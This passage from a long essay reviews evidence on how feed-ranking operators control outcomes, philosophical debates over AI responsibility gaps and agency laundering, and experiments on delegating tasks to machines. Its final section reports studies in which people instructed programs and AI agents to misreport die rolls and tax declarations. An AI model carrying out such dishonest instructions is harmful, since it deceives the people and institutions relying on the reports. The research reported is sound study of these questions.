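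In other cases, employees knew how to improve the selection but could not get approval. In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of an emoji reaction from five likes to four. Its researchers confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. Managers rejected proposals to count "angry" for less than the other emojis until 2020, when they reduced all reactions to 1.5 likes and then "angry" to zero. Data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were no less active.

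Hagey and Horwitz describe a similar dispute over a boost for posts that the system predicted long chains of people would reshare. In tests, reducing the boost for posts about health and civic matters reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When a team leader proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if it noticeably reduced "meaningful social interactions", by then a target in its own right. In August 2021, Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests of a related change for political content.

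Facebook's experience therefore supports Just and Latzer only in part. The company did not foresee how publishers and parties would respond, and its rules meant to demote harmful posts failed for the highest-scoring ones. But when it removed the weight on anger, the selection changed as its researchers had expected. Facebook could have made this change at least a year earlier but decided not to.

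### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 US election, Meta, then called Facebook, worked with academics on experiments that changed people's feeds. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users either to the usual ranking or to a chronological feed with the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December and measured both which posts the feeds selected and how that selection affected users.

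The chronological feed greatly changed what Facebook users saw. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), they saw over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources but only about half as much uncivil content. Posts from sources that shared their politics fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent of what they saw. They also spent much less time on the site. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on polarisation, knowledge of the election or political participation.

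*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a different change on 23,377 users. Facebook showed some of them about a third less content from politically like-minded friends, groups and pages. This had no measurable effect on eight attitudes the researchers had specified beforehand, including dislike of the opposing party. Another experiment in the project removed all reshared posts from people's feeds and did not detectably change polarisation either.

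The operator could reliably change what people saw, but this did not change their opinions, so anyone who wanted to reduce polarisation by these means would have been disappointed. The results do not show that Facebook could not control its effects, because a company that wanted its ranking to be politically neutral might have been pleased to learn that replacing it made no difference to people's politics.

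The main dispute concerns the comparison group. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to reduce the spread of false claims of voter fraud. The "usual" feed in the experiment therefore differed from Facebook's normal feed for part of the period, and Guess and colleagues had not reported the changes.

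In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If we set the chronological feed's share at 100, the ranked feed's was about 59. Using another set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent after the election. If the emergency changes caused that entire fall and affected the ranked feed throughout the experiment, the ranked feed's share without them would have been 59/0.76, or about 78. The gap would then have been 22 per cent instead of 41.

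That calculation probably overstates the correction, because nearly six weeks of the experiment came before election day. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. But if the changes caused even part of the fall, Facebook's usual ranking filtered out less misinformation than the experiment suggests. The correction has less bearing on the results for attitudes, which showed no effect even though the two feeds differed greatly.

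There are other reasons to be cautious about the findings on attitudes. Three months may be too short to change attitudes, and people with the chronological feed still had friends whose posts came from ranked feeds. Michael Wagner, an academic the project appointed to observe it, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

The emergency changes are evidence that operators have some control over outcomes. Facebook's staff could alter the ranking for a whole country within days, and the data suggest that people then saw less untrustworthy news. The company later withdrew the measures, and some employees said it did so because the measures hindered growth.

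### Turning X's ranking up, down and off

Two experiments on X did find political effects, and neither needed X's cooperation. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that rearranged X's feed before the user saw it. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans used the extension for ten days, and it left their feeds unchanged for the first three.

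In one experiment with 727 participants, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In a separate experiment with 529 participants, it added hostile posts to the feeds of the treated group. The researchers measured both the selection of posts and its effects on people.

The first change reduced exposure to hostile posts by 91.2 per cent compared with the control group, and the second increased it by 23.1 per cent. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw less hostility rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer at the end than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warmer group and 0.17 to 4.79 for the colder one. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American partisan hostility.

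During the week, seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4, and seeing more of them increased both by similar amounts. These effects on emotion had disappeared by the final survey. Seeing fewer or more hostile posts did not significantly affect how often people visited X, or how much they liked and reposted, although a larger study might find a small difference.

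Outsiders could therefore choose an effect, change the ranking and move people in the intended direction. This is better evidence of control over effects than the Facebook experiments provided, perhaps because the change targeted hostile posts directly. But the effect was small compared with the change in the selection. A 91 per cent reduction and a 23 per cent increase also moved people by similar amounts, so doubling a change in the feed might not double its effect. With such wide margins, nobody could work out from these results how large an adjustment would produce, say, four degrees of warmth.

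The second experiment compared X's own ranking with no ranking. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited American users in the summer of 2023 and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed, either the ranked "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table gives each effect in percentage points, relative to people who stayed with their previous feed.

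| Outcome | Switching on (1,206 people) | Switching off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

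The figures for following accounts come from the smaller number of people who shared their account names. All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off are. Taking all the questions about policy and current events together, switching on moved people's answers 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The estimate for switching off was 0.02, and the group was large enough to rule out a full reversal, which would have been about −0.12. Neither switch affected party allegiance or dislike of the other party.

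Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people chose to follow explain this result. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and less than half as many from news organisations. Users who had just switched it on began to follow some of the conservative activists it showed them. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so the algorithm's earlier selection still affects what people see after they turn it off. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

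This would also help explain why switching Facebook users to a chronological feed had so little political effect. Participants in that experiment had used ranked feeds beforehand, so any lasting influence on their views or on the pages they followed would already have happened.

However, the experiment tested switching the algorithm on and switching it off in different people. Those who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed were, on average, slightly older and better educated than those who had not. The difference between switching on and off remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality. The results also concern X in 2023, before the company rebuilt its ranking around a language model. To show directly that switching off does not undo switching on, researchers would need a group that switched the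 algorithm on and then off.

The experiment does not show whether X wanted to make its users more conservative, so the shift may have been intended, a by-product of maximising engagement, or both. It does suggest that an operator that regretted the effect could not reverse it just by turning the ranking off. A newspaper cannot reverse its influence on readers either, but yesterday's front page does not determine which stories appear tomorrow, whereas the accounts people found through the algorithm continue to fill their feeds.

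### The case for algorithms being easier to control

Operators of algorithms arguably control outcomes better than editors do, contrary to Just and Latzer. An operator can log every post its system shows, along with the score that put it there. Mr Gates's reasons survive only because White asked him to write them on the stories he rejected. An operator can also test two rankings on randomly chosen users before choosing one and applying it to the whole service at once. A publisher can issue new guidelines, but editors interpret them differently, forget them or quietly ignore them.

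This is convincing for the selection as a whole. A publisher with a thousand editors could hardly have reduced the weight given to angry reactions to zero overnight, or shown hostile material 91 per cent less often. But an editor has better control over individual items. She can leave out a false rumour about the local doctor because she doubts it, while the operator controls only the general rule that determines whether such rumours spread. Some Facebook posts received scores of a billion, which shows how badly a general rule can fail in a few cases even when it works in most.

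Testing is less useful for controlling effects. According to Metz, Facebook said it had tried three versions of the 2018 ranking on some of its users before launch. Such tests can show how readers react, but they give publishers and political parties little reason to change what they produce. A party gains almost nothing by becoming more aggressive if only 1 per cent of users have a ranking that rewards arguments, but it gains a great deal once everybody has it. The tests could therefore have been sound and still missed the reaction that Peretti and the Polish party described.

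An operator could make its tests more informative by introducing a ranking in one whole country first, so that local publishers have time to adapt. But the result might not apply in other countries or later years, so the ranking may still need correcting. Facebook found in April 2018 that its new ranking was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and by September it had adopted a different mixture of conversation and video in 11 countries. In early 2019 its ranking team concluded that pursuing "meaningful social interactions" no longer increased how often people visited.

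Being able to change everything at once is also a risk, because a bad change takes effect everywhere. If an editor at one newspaper develops a weakness for sensational stories, readers can still find different choices in other newspapers. Merrill and Oremus report that low-quality videos spread extremely fast when Facebook gave live videos up to 600 times the usual weight. The company did not cap the weight at 60 until after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Editors who resist instructions are harder for a publisher to control, but some will also resist bad instructions.

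On this evidence, operators control the general pattern of selection better than publishers do, while editors control individual stories better. Neither reliably controls the effects. Operators can measure those effects more easily and correct some of them sooner, but their mistakes reach far more people.

### Comparing predictability

None of these studies measures the predictability of an editorial system and an algorithm on the same scale. The experiment on the German news site comes closest, because an editor and an algorithm filled the same position on the same page for randomly assigned readers. But Claussen and colleagues compared how many clicks each obtained, and did not compare forecasts with results.

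To compare editors with the operators of algorithms, researchers could ask an editor and an algorithm's engineers to forecast every evening which story would be in fourth place at noon the next day and what proportion of readers would click on it. If the page were personalised, the engineers would have to forecast how many readers would see each story. If either side expected 5 per cent of readers to click and 4 per cent did, the error would be one percentage point. After a few months, the researchers could compare the two sides' average errors in forecasting the selection and, separately, the clicks.

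The editor and the engineers might do well at different tasks. The editor might know which story she would choose but not how many people would read it, while the engineers might find it easier to forecast clicks than which story the algorithm would choose. The algorithm's poor results on days with surprising news suggest that its forecasts would be least reliable then. This is only a guess, because the editor could have picked a better story on those days and been just as wrong about how many people would click.

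## Can a machine cause harm for which nobody is responsible?

If engineers cannot foresee what a feed will show a particular person, it may seem unfair to blame them for a harmful selection, and pointless to blame the software. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that someone should be responsible for the harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. They disagree about whether such gaps exist.

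Suppose a 14-year-old girl watches several sad videos one night. The app's recommender, which engineers built to increase viewing time, records that she watches such videos to the end. Over the next month it shows her more and more material about self-harm, and she injures herself. Nobody at the company wanted this. The company had banned videos that encourage self-harm, but its filter missed some, and other videos harmed her mainly because she saw so many.

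### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines cause harms of this kind. His argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers and users of learning machines lack such knowledge and control over some outcomes.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
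4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for those outcomes.

The manufacturer of an ordinary machine states in the operating manual what the machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the consequences. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that changes its own rules after the sale fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. The lift isn't faulty, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility for the harm they cause.

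He says little in defence of premise 3, and some philosophers reject it. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* challenges it directly, and *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) examines how people can and cannot hold machines responsible. The premise seems to hold for the girl's recommender, since a program that estimates viewing time cannot judge whether it is hurting anyone. Even if a machine were blameworthy, that would not excuse the people who chose to use it.

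### What the makers could know

Whether premise 2 is true depends on how one describes the outcome. Nobody at the company could have known that this girl would see these videos. But suppose the company had estimated from its tests that the recommender would harm one teenager in 10,000 in this way. With a million teenage users, it should expect about 100 such cases. Even with 100,000 users, the chance of no cases would be about 1 in 22,000, if the cases are independent. Someone who drops bricks from a motorway bridge doesn't know whom they will hit either, but that doesn't excuse them.

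Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular lift will. But people can be responsible for taking a risk without being certain of the result, as one of his own examples shows. A program diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available, and it raises many false alarms because its programmers wanted it to miss as few cancers as possible. They certainly foresaw false alarms, so if they are blameless when a healthy patient gets a terrible fright, it is because they weighed the risks sensibly.

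One reply to Matthias is therefore that people must answer for choosing to release an unpredictable machine. He partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without warning of their dangers, but he calls that a different point. This is fair if the manufacturer gave a proper warning and the buyer accepted a small risk, but less so for the app, whose company chose to give children a recommender that increases viewing time. Matthias also argues that society has no simpler machines for its hardest tasks. That may be true of a tower with 16 lifts, but the company could have shown teenagers the newest videos from accounts they follow. Such a feed might also contain harmful material, but the girl's continued watching would not cause it to add more.

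In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher objects that people do not call the makers of other useful devices reckless just because a device might hurt someone. He thinks it would be unfair to blame designers for behaviour they could not reasonably have expected. This is a good objection to blaming everyone who releases a learning machine, but it still allows blame when the risk was large, the tests were poor or a safer design was available.

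Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that a responsibility gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. He imagines an engineer who builds and dispatches a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks. She cannot predict what it will do, but she is plainly to blame when it injures bystanders. Königs then challenges those who believe in such gaps to name conduct that is blameless when it leads a learning machine to do harm but would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine.

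A machine that learns might cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Suppose two engineers each test a machine for a month, and both machines later show a dangerous fault. The ordinary machine had its fault all along, and a careful tester would have found it. The learning machine acquired its fault by learning in the second month, after the tests, so its engineer has an excuse that the other lacks. That excuse is stronger for someone who sells a machine and never sees it again than for the operator of a feed, who can check every day what the system is showing to children.

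### Answering without fault

Premise 1 is also open to doubt. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call the conditions of knowledge and control a red herring, because cognitive science shows that people often lack insight into their own actions and firm control over them. If these limits removed responsibility, they would do so even when no machine was involved. Vallor and Vierkant argue that the real difficulty is that people share vulnerability with one another but not with AI systems. Their comparison shows that imperfect knowledge does not by itself excuse someone, but complete and unavoidable ignorance still might.

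Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that people can be responsible even for harm they could not have avoided. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver is morally answerable. The parents may demand an account, and he owes them one, even if he can say only that he did his best and failed.

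For Kiener, it is enough that a person caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. He supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver's precautions failed to prevent the harm, so explaining himself is part of the next best thing he can do. Unlike a defendant under strict liability, he can still escape blame by showing that he took care.

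On this view, many people are responsible for the harm to the girl. The engineers who trained the recommender, the people who tested it and the managers who chose its objective all contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against it. The artist who drew the app's icon may have attracted users, but had no such duty.

Other philosophers, such as David Shoemaker, hold that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, which would mean that the driver is not answerable. They could say that he owes the parents only kindness. But a passer-by who saw the accident also owes them kindness, and Kiener's view accounts for why the parents can demand that the driver, but not the passer-by, explain what precautions he took.

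Whether Kiener's argument refutes Matthias depends on what "responsible" means. Matthias counts people as responsible if they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or if others may rightly resent or praise them. Kiener closes the responsibility gap in the first sense but not in the second. Many people at the company may owe the girl's parents an explanation even if none of them deserves blame.

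Someone might also volunteer to take responsibility for the harm. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asks whether people can do this simply by saying so, much as they can give consent. The company's head could tell the parents that preventing the harm was the company's job and promise to answer their questions. That would be better than silence, but it only helps if someone is willing to do it.

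### Many hands

Responsibility can also seem to disappear when many people contribute to a harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" among public officials in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in the 1990s. At the app's company, one team chose viewing time as the objective, another built the filter, a third decided how many similar videos could appear in a row, and a fourth wrote the settings for young users. If the harm required all four choices, each team can say it did too little to bear the whole responsibility.

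This could happen with a fixed program that everyone understood. Königs's engineer, by contrast, designs, builds and operates her vehicle alone, so the machine's autonomy is the only remaining difficulty. To tell the problems apart, one can imagine that a single person had made all four choices at the company. The problem is many hands if that person would have been to blame, and Matthias's gap if even that person could not have foreseen or prevented the harm.

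Kiener argues that a person's responsibility doesn't shrink because others share it. In one of his examples, a car's software speeds up because it mistakes a break in the fog for a clear road, and the owner has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither problem alone would have caused a crash. He holds both the software's engineer and the owner answerable for the whole crash, though one may have a stronger duty to answer. Danaher expects that when blame is spread over a large team, each member's share will be too small to match a serious harm. The two positions are compatible because Kiener's concerns a duty to explain, which several people can each owe in full, while Danaher's concerns blame, which depends on how badly each person behaved.

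The girl's parents may not want hundreds of separate explanations. If a company can be responsible as a group, as List argues, it can give them a single explanation. It may also know more than any of its members. One team sees that some teenagers watch sad videos for hours, another that the filter misses new slang, and a third that parents are complaining. Nobody has combined these facts, though the company could have done so.

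Group responsibility has limits. It would be odd to treat everyone who contributed to the harm as one responsible group, because the people who made the videos never made a decision together with the engineers. And if no amount of cooperation would have revealed the danger, the company has the same excuse as its employees, that it could not have known.

With AI agents, even the parts may belong to different owners. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) warns that there may be no traceable causal link between an agent's decision and any particular human. Burgess still holds the agent's owner ultimately responsible for it, reasoning that whoever receives something from another party chooses whether to accept it. By the same principle, the end user is finally responsible for using the whole chain of services. That may be fair to an adult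 who sets up an agent, but applied to the recommender, it would make a 14-year-old responsible for what she agreed to watch, even though the system had learned what she found hard to resist.

### Four gaps and a wish for punishment

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of several gaps. The table applies their four gaps to the girl's case, adding a state school because the third gap concerns public bodies.

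| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented the harm |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their conduct to one another | The engineers cannot tell the parents why the model chose these videos |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to a forum | The girl's school told pupils to use the app but cannot find out how it works |
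| Active responsibility | People who see and fulfil their duty to prevent harm | The engineers think only about viewing time and leave children's welfare to others |

Learning machines are only one cause of gaps in culpability. The school's problem may come from the company's trade secrets, and bureaucracies produced such gaps long before computers could learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that more explainable models would be enough. Explanations still matter to the people harmed. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, connects the demand for explainable AI with what responsible people owe to the people their systems affect.

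The gap in active responsibility is not really like the others, because it is a failure by a responsible person. An engineer who ignores a duty to protect children still has the duty, and others can blame the engineer for neglecting it. Such neglect may lead to the other gaps.

Danaher's retribution gap arises when people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves punishment. An insurance fund could compensate the girl's family even if nobody was at fault, but it could not give them a culprit. Danaher cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms, even at a cost to themselves, and tend to match the punishment to what the offender deserves. He thinks people deserve punishment only for harm that they intended or caused through recklessness or gross negligence. As machines act more independently, their makers will often meet none of these conditions, and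 the machines cannot deserve punishment either.

Danaher recognises that this mismatch is compatible with justice, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. The danger is that people will find a scapegoat, such as a junior moderator who approved one of the girl's videos. Danaher considers making executives answer for their machines as commanders answer for their troops. Punishing executives would be fairer if they knew the rule in advance, but he warns that it might still conflict with people's sense of what they deserve.

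### Accidents before learning machines

Even before machines could learn, some harms were nobody's fault. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who is steering a vehicle on Mars when it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, so the technician isn't to blame, and society bears the loss. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare learning machines to bridges. People accept that a bridge may collapse without anyone being to blame, if its builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept learning machines on similar terms, if the risk to society and to each individual is as low as technically feasible.

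Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute, because engineers broadly agree on what counts as careful bridge-building but not on what counts as reasonable care with AI. This reply holds in the girl's case, since there is no accepted figure for how many harmful videos a filter may miss. That is a reason to set a standard, but it does not show that nobody can be responsible until one exists.

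Tigard argues that there is no responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his reasoning as follows: either some human is responsible for a harm, so there is no gap, or nobody is, so the demand for a responsible person is misplaced and there is again no gap. This works for blame, since the girl's parents would be mistaken to look for a culprit if the harm to her was unforeseeable, however natural that would be. It works less well for explanations, which the parents could reasonably want even if nobody was to blame.

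Harm from a recommender may feel different from harm caused by a collapsing bridge, because the recommender does something a person might do. Johannes Himmelreich, whom Königs quotes, defines a responsibility gap as a case where nobody is responsible for what a machine did, but a human who did the same thing would be. A librarian who gave the girl more books about self-harm every night would be responsible. Königs objects that the answer depends on which human one imagines. A courier who delivered the same books in sealed parcels would not be responsible, and the recommender, which cannot understand the videos, is in some ways more like the courier.

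Königs also asks why anyone should worry about responsibility gaps if they do exist. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who can escape blame will take less care. Königs answers that a gap never excuses carelessness, so the incentive to take care remains. He is right in principle, but the incentive works only if outsiders can tell a careful company from a careless one, and the company holds most of the evidence.

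Robert Sparrow's work on war raises a different worry. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* retells his example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow thinks that killing people when nobody is responsible treats them like vermin. Königs replies that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, even if that requires autonomous weapons. Likewise, most parents would probably choose a recommender that harmed fewer children over human curators who harmed more but were easier to blame.

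*Tragic Choices* goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. When every option wrongs somebody, as when two patients need the only ventilator, leaving the choice to a machine might spare a doctor lasting guilt. The girl's case is different because the company could have protected her by giving up some viewing time.

Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* replied to Königs in 2025 that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This is partly a dispute about words. *Instrumental Robots* (2020) describes a gap as a case in which nobody seems to be responsible although somebody ought to be, which makes it a problem by definition. Königs had already said that he would deny that gaps exist if the word meant this. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective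 and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating them would help in the girl's case, since the company may have had plenty of control over the recommender but known too little about the danger.

### Agency laundering

A careless company can also claim that there is a responsibility gap when there isn't one. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call this kind of evasion agency laundering, by analogy with money laundering, and define it by five conditions.

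1. They are morally responsible for some matter.
2. They ensure that another person, process or thing plays a part in causing what happens.
3. They suggest that its part has qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how far they caused the outcome themselves.
5. As a result, they fail to account adequately for events for which they are responsible.

For example, the head of a university department might want to abolish a subject, appoint a committee of people who agree, and then tell angry colleagues that the committee decided. If the head had set up the committee out of a sincere belief in democratic government, this would not be laundering, even if the result was just as easy to foresee, because the head would have given the true reason for delegating the decision.

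Rubel and colleagues apply the idea to Facebook, whose automated advertising system offered the category "Jew hater" in 2017. When the news organisation ProPublica revealed this, the company's chief operating officer said that it had "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way". Her statement was probably true, but it drew attention to the algorithm and away from Facebook's decision to sell advertisements with so little human supervision.

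Not every use of an algorithm to influence people is laundering. Rubel and colleagues discuss two features of Uber's app and count only the second as laundering. The first reminds drivers how close they are to an earnings target, and Uber openly says this is meant to keep them driving. The second predicts where high demand will raise fares, but drivers who go there may increase the supply so much that the higher fares vanish. Uber's co-founder said that the market set the price, although Uber had designed the pricing and sent the drivers.

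Agency laundering requires someone who is responsible, whereas in a true responsibility gap nobody is. The two can be hard to distinguish because people can say "The system learned this by itself" in either case. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to gallop and injures a child. If the manufacturer never fully tested whether the robot could knock over a toddler, and then argues that nobody can predict a learning machine, Rubel and colleagues would call that defense laundering. They leave open whether true gaps exist and whether people can launder their agency unintentionally.

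The girl's parents could test such a plea by asking who chose the objective, what the company tested on teenagers' accounts and which complaints it had received. A company that answered fully would not be laundering its agency, even if it still could not explain why a particular video had appeared.

### After a warning

Suppose the girl's psychologist sends the company a record of what the girl saw and adds that two other patients had similar feeds. The company still can't predict which video the recommender will choose next, but it now knows what kind of harm to expect. It could prevent much of that harm by limiting how many videos on one subject appear in a row, or by turning off personal recommendations for everyone under 18.

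If the company changes nothing and a fourth teenager comes to harm, it can no longer rely on premise 2. Königs would call its conduct reckless if it knew that the risk was high. Danaher would also allow punishment for reckless indifference, so the retribution gap might close. In Simpson and Müller's comparison, the company is now like engineers who have seen cracks in the bridge. Kiener would already have expected the company to answer for what happened to the first girl, and it must now also explain why it did nothing afterwards.

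A single letter at first creates a duty to investigate, since it does not prove that the recommender caused the harm and a large operator may receive thousands of complaints a day. How quickly the company must act depends on how serious the harm is and how burdensome a precaution would be. A new filter might take weeks to build, but turning off recommendations for teenagers might take an afternoon. If the company leaves them on while it builds the filter, it is accepting the risk on the teenagers' behalf.

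The letter may also reach only a support worker who cannot change the ranking. The manager in charge of the recommender may then have an honest excuse, but the company does not, because it decided where such letters go. If a company avoided measuring what teenagers see so that it would never know, it would be to blame for its ignorance.

The company might instead investigate at once, improve the filter and check the results, but the recommender then selects videos with new slang that the filter does not recognise. The next injury could be bad luck for which nobody deserves blame. But after a third or fourth failure, the company knows that its filters do not keep up, and it has to justify using the recommender for children at all.

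## How does delegating to a machine change conduct and blame?

Königs holds that people still have reason to take care when a machine does the work. In practice, this view depends on whether delegating weakens their scruples and whether observers still blame them. Researchers have tested both in experiments, usually with small sums of money at stake.

### Delegating to another person

People used human deputies to avoid blame long before they had machines, so delegation to humans provides a baseline for delegation to machines. In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), students in Zurich played a game in groups of four. The first player could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for the first and second players and 1 each for the two receivers. They could also leave the choice to the second player. Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs, and one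 of the receivers could give up a point to deduct up to seven from the others.

In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which chose the unfair split 40 per cent of the time. The table shows the average number of points receivers took away after an unfair split.

| Who made the unfair choice | Taken from first player | Taken from second player |
|---|---|---|
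| First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player (die version) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person reduced the first player's punishment by 69 per cent, and delegating to a die by 36 per cent. Many first players seem to have anticipated this, as 17 per cent delegated to the second player when receivers could not punish anyone and 56 per cent did when receivers could. Delegation became more common over ten rounds, but receivers did not learn to punish it more.

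Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure of responsibility, defined as each person's share in raising the probability of the unfair split. Suppose a receiver puts that probability at 0.3 at the start and at 0.4 once the first player has delegated. If the second player then chooses the unfair split, the probability rises to 1. The first player caused 0.1 of the total rise of 0.7, or one-seventh, and the second player caused the rest. This measure accounted for more of the variation in punishment than measures based on outcomes or intentions. Because it assigns no responsibility to chance, a first player who raises the probability by using a die is fully responsible under the measure, but receivers punished such players less than it predicts.

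An AI system can choose among options, like the second player, but nobody can take money from it, just as nobody can take money from the die. If observers treat it like a die, delegating to it should protect a person from punishment less than delegating to a human would.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegation can also change what people are willing to do. In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, which Bartling and Fischbacher discuss, delegating to another person made the division of money less fair. The person in charge felt less responsible, and the deputy felt he was only carrying out orders.

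In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether machines have a similar effect. They asked 597 Americans to report ten die rolls and paid one US cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so lying could earn at most 25 cents more. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had to delegate the reports to a simple program in one of three ways.

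| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose examples for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | about 15% |

People who wrote rules for the program had to spell out the lie, for instance by telling it to report a 6 whenever the die showed a 2, while people given a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" could cheat just by turning it towards profit. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would cheat more when they could leave the method to the machine. They had not predicted that rule-writers would also cheat more than people who reported for themselves, and deniability does not explain this result well, because a rule states the lie explicitly.

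In a second study of 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, whichever kind of program it was, and their levels of honesty were almost the same as in the first study. The 15 per cent figure partly reflects a strict definition, because anyone who set the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as at least a partial cheat. But the pattern also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported.

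Operators of feeds usually set goals too, such as longer viewing time, which a company may achieve by showing better videos. In the experiment, nobody could honestly earn more from a fixed set of die rolls, so participants who chose profit must have known that they were asking for false reports. The experiment is therefore good evidence about people who want a dishonest result without having to describe it, but it does not measure how careless people become when they set a goal that a machine could meet honestly.

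### Machines that follow dishonest instructions

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with the rules. Requests to cheat were not significantly more common in instructions for machines than in those for people. In a similar experiment, participants earned money and had to declare it for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents 85.0 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference.

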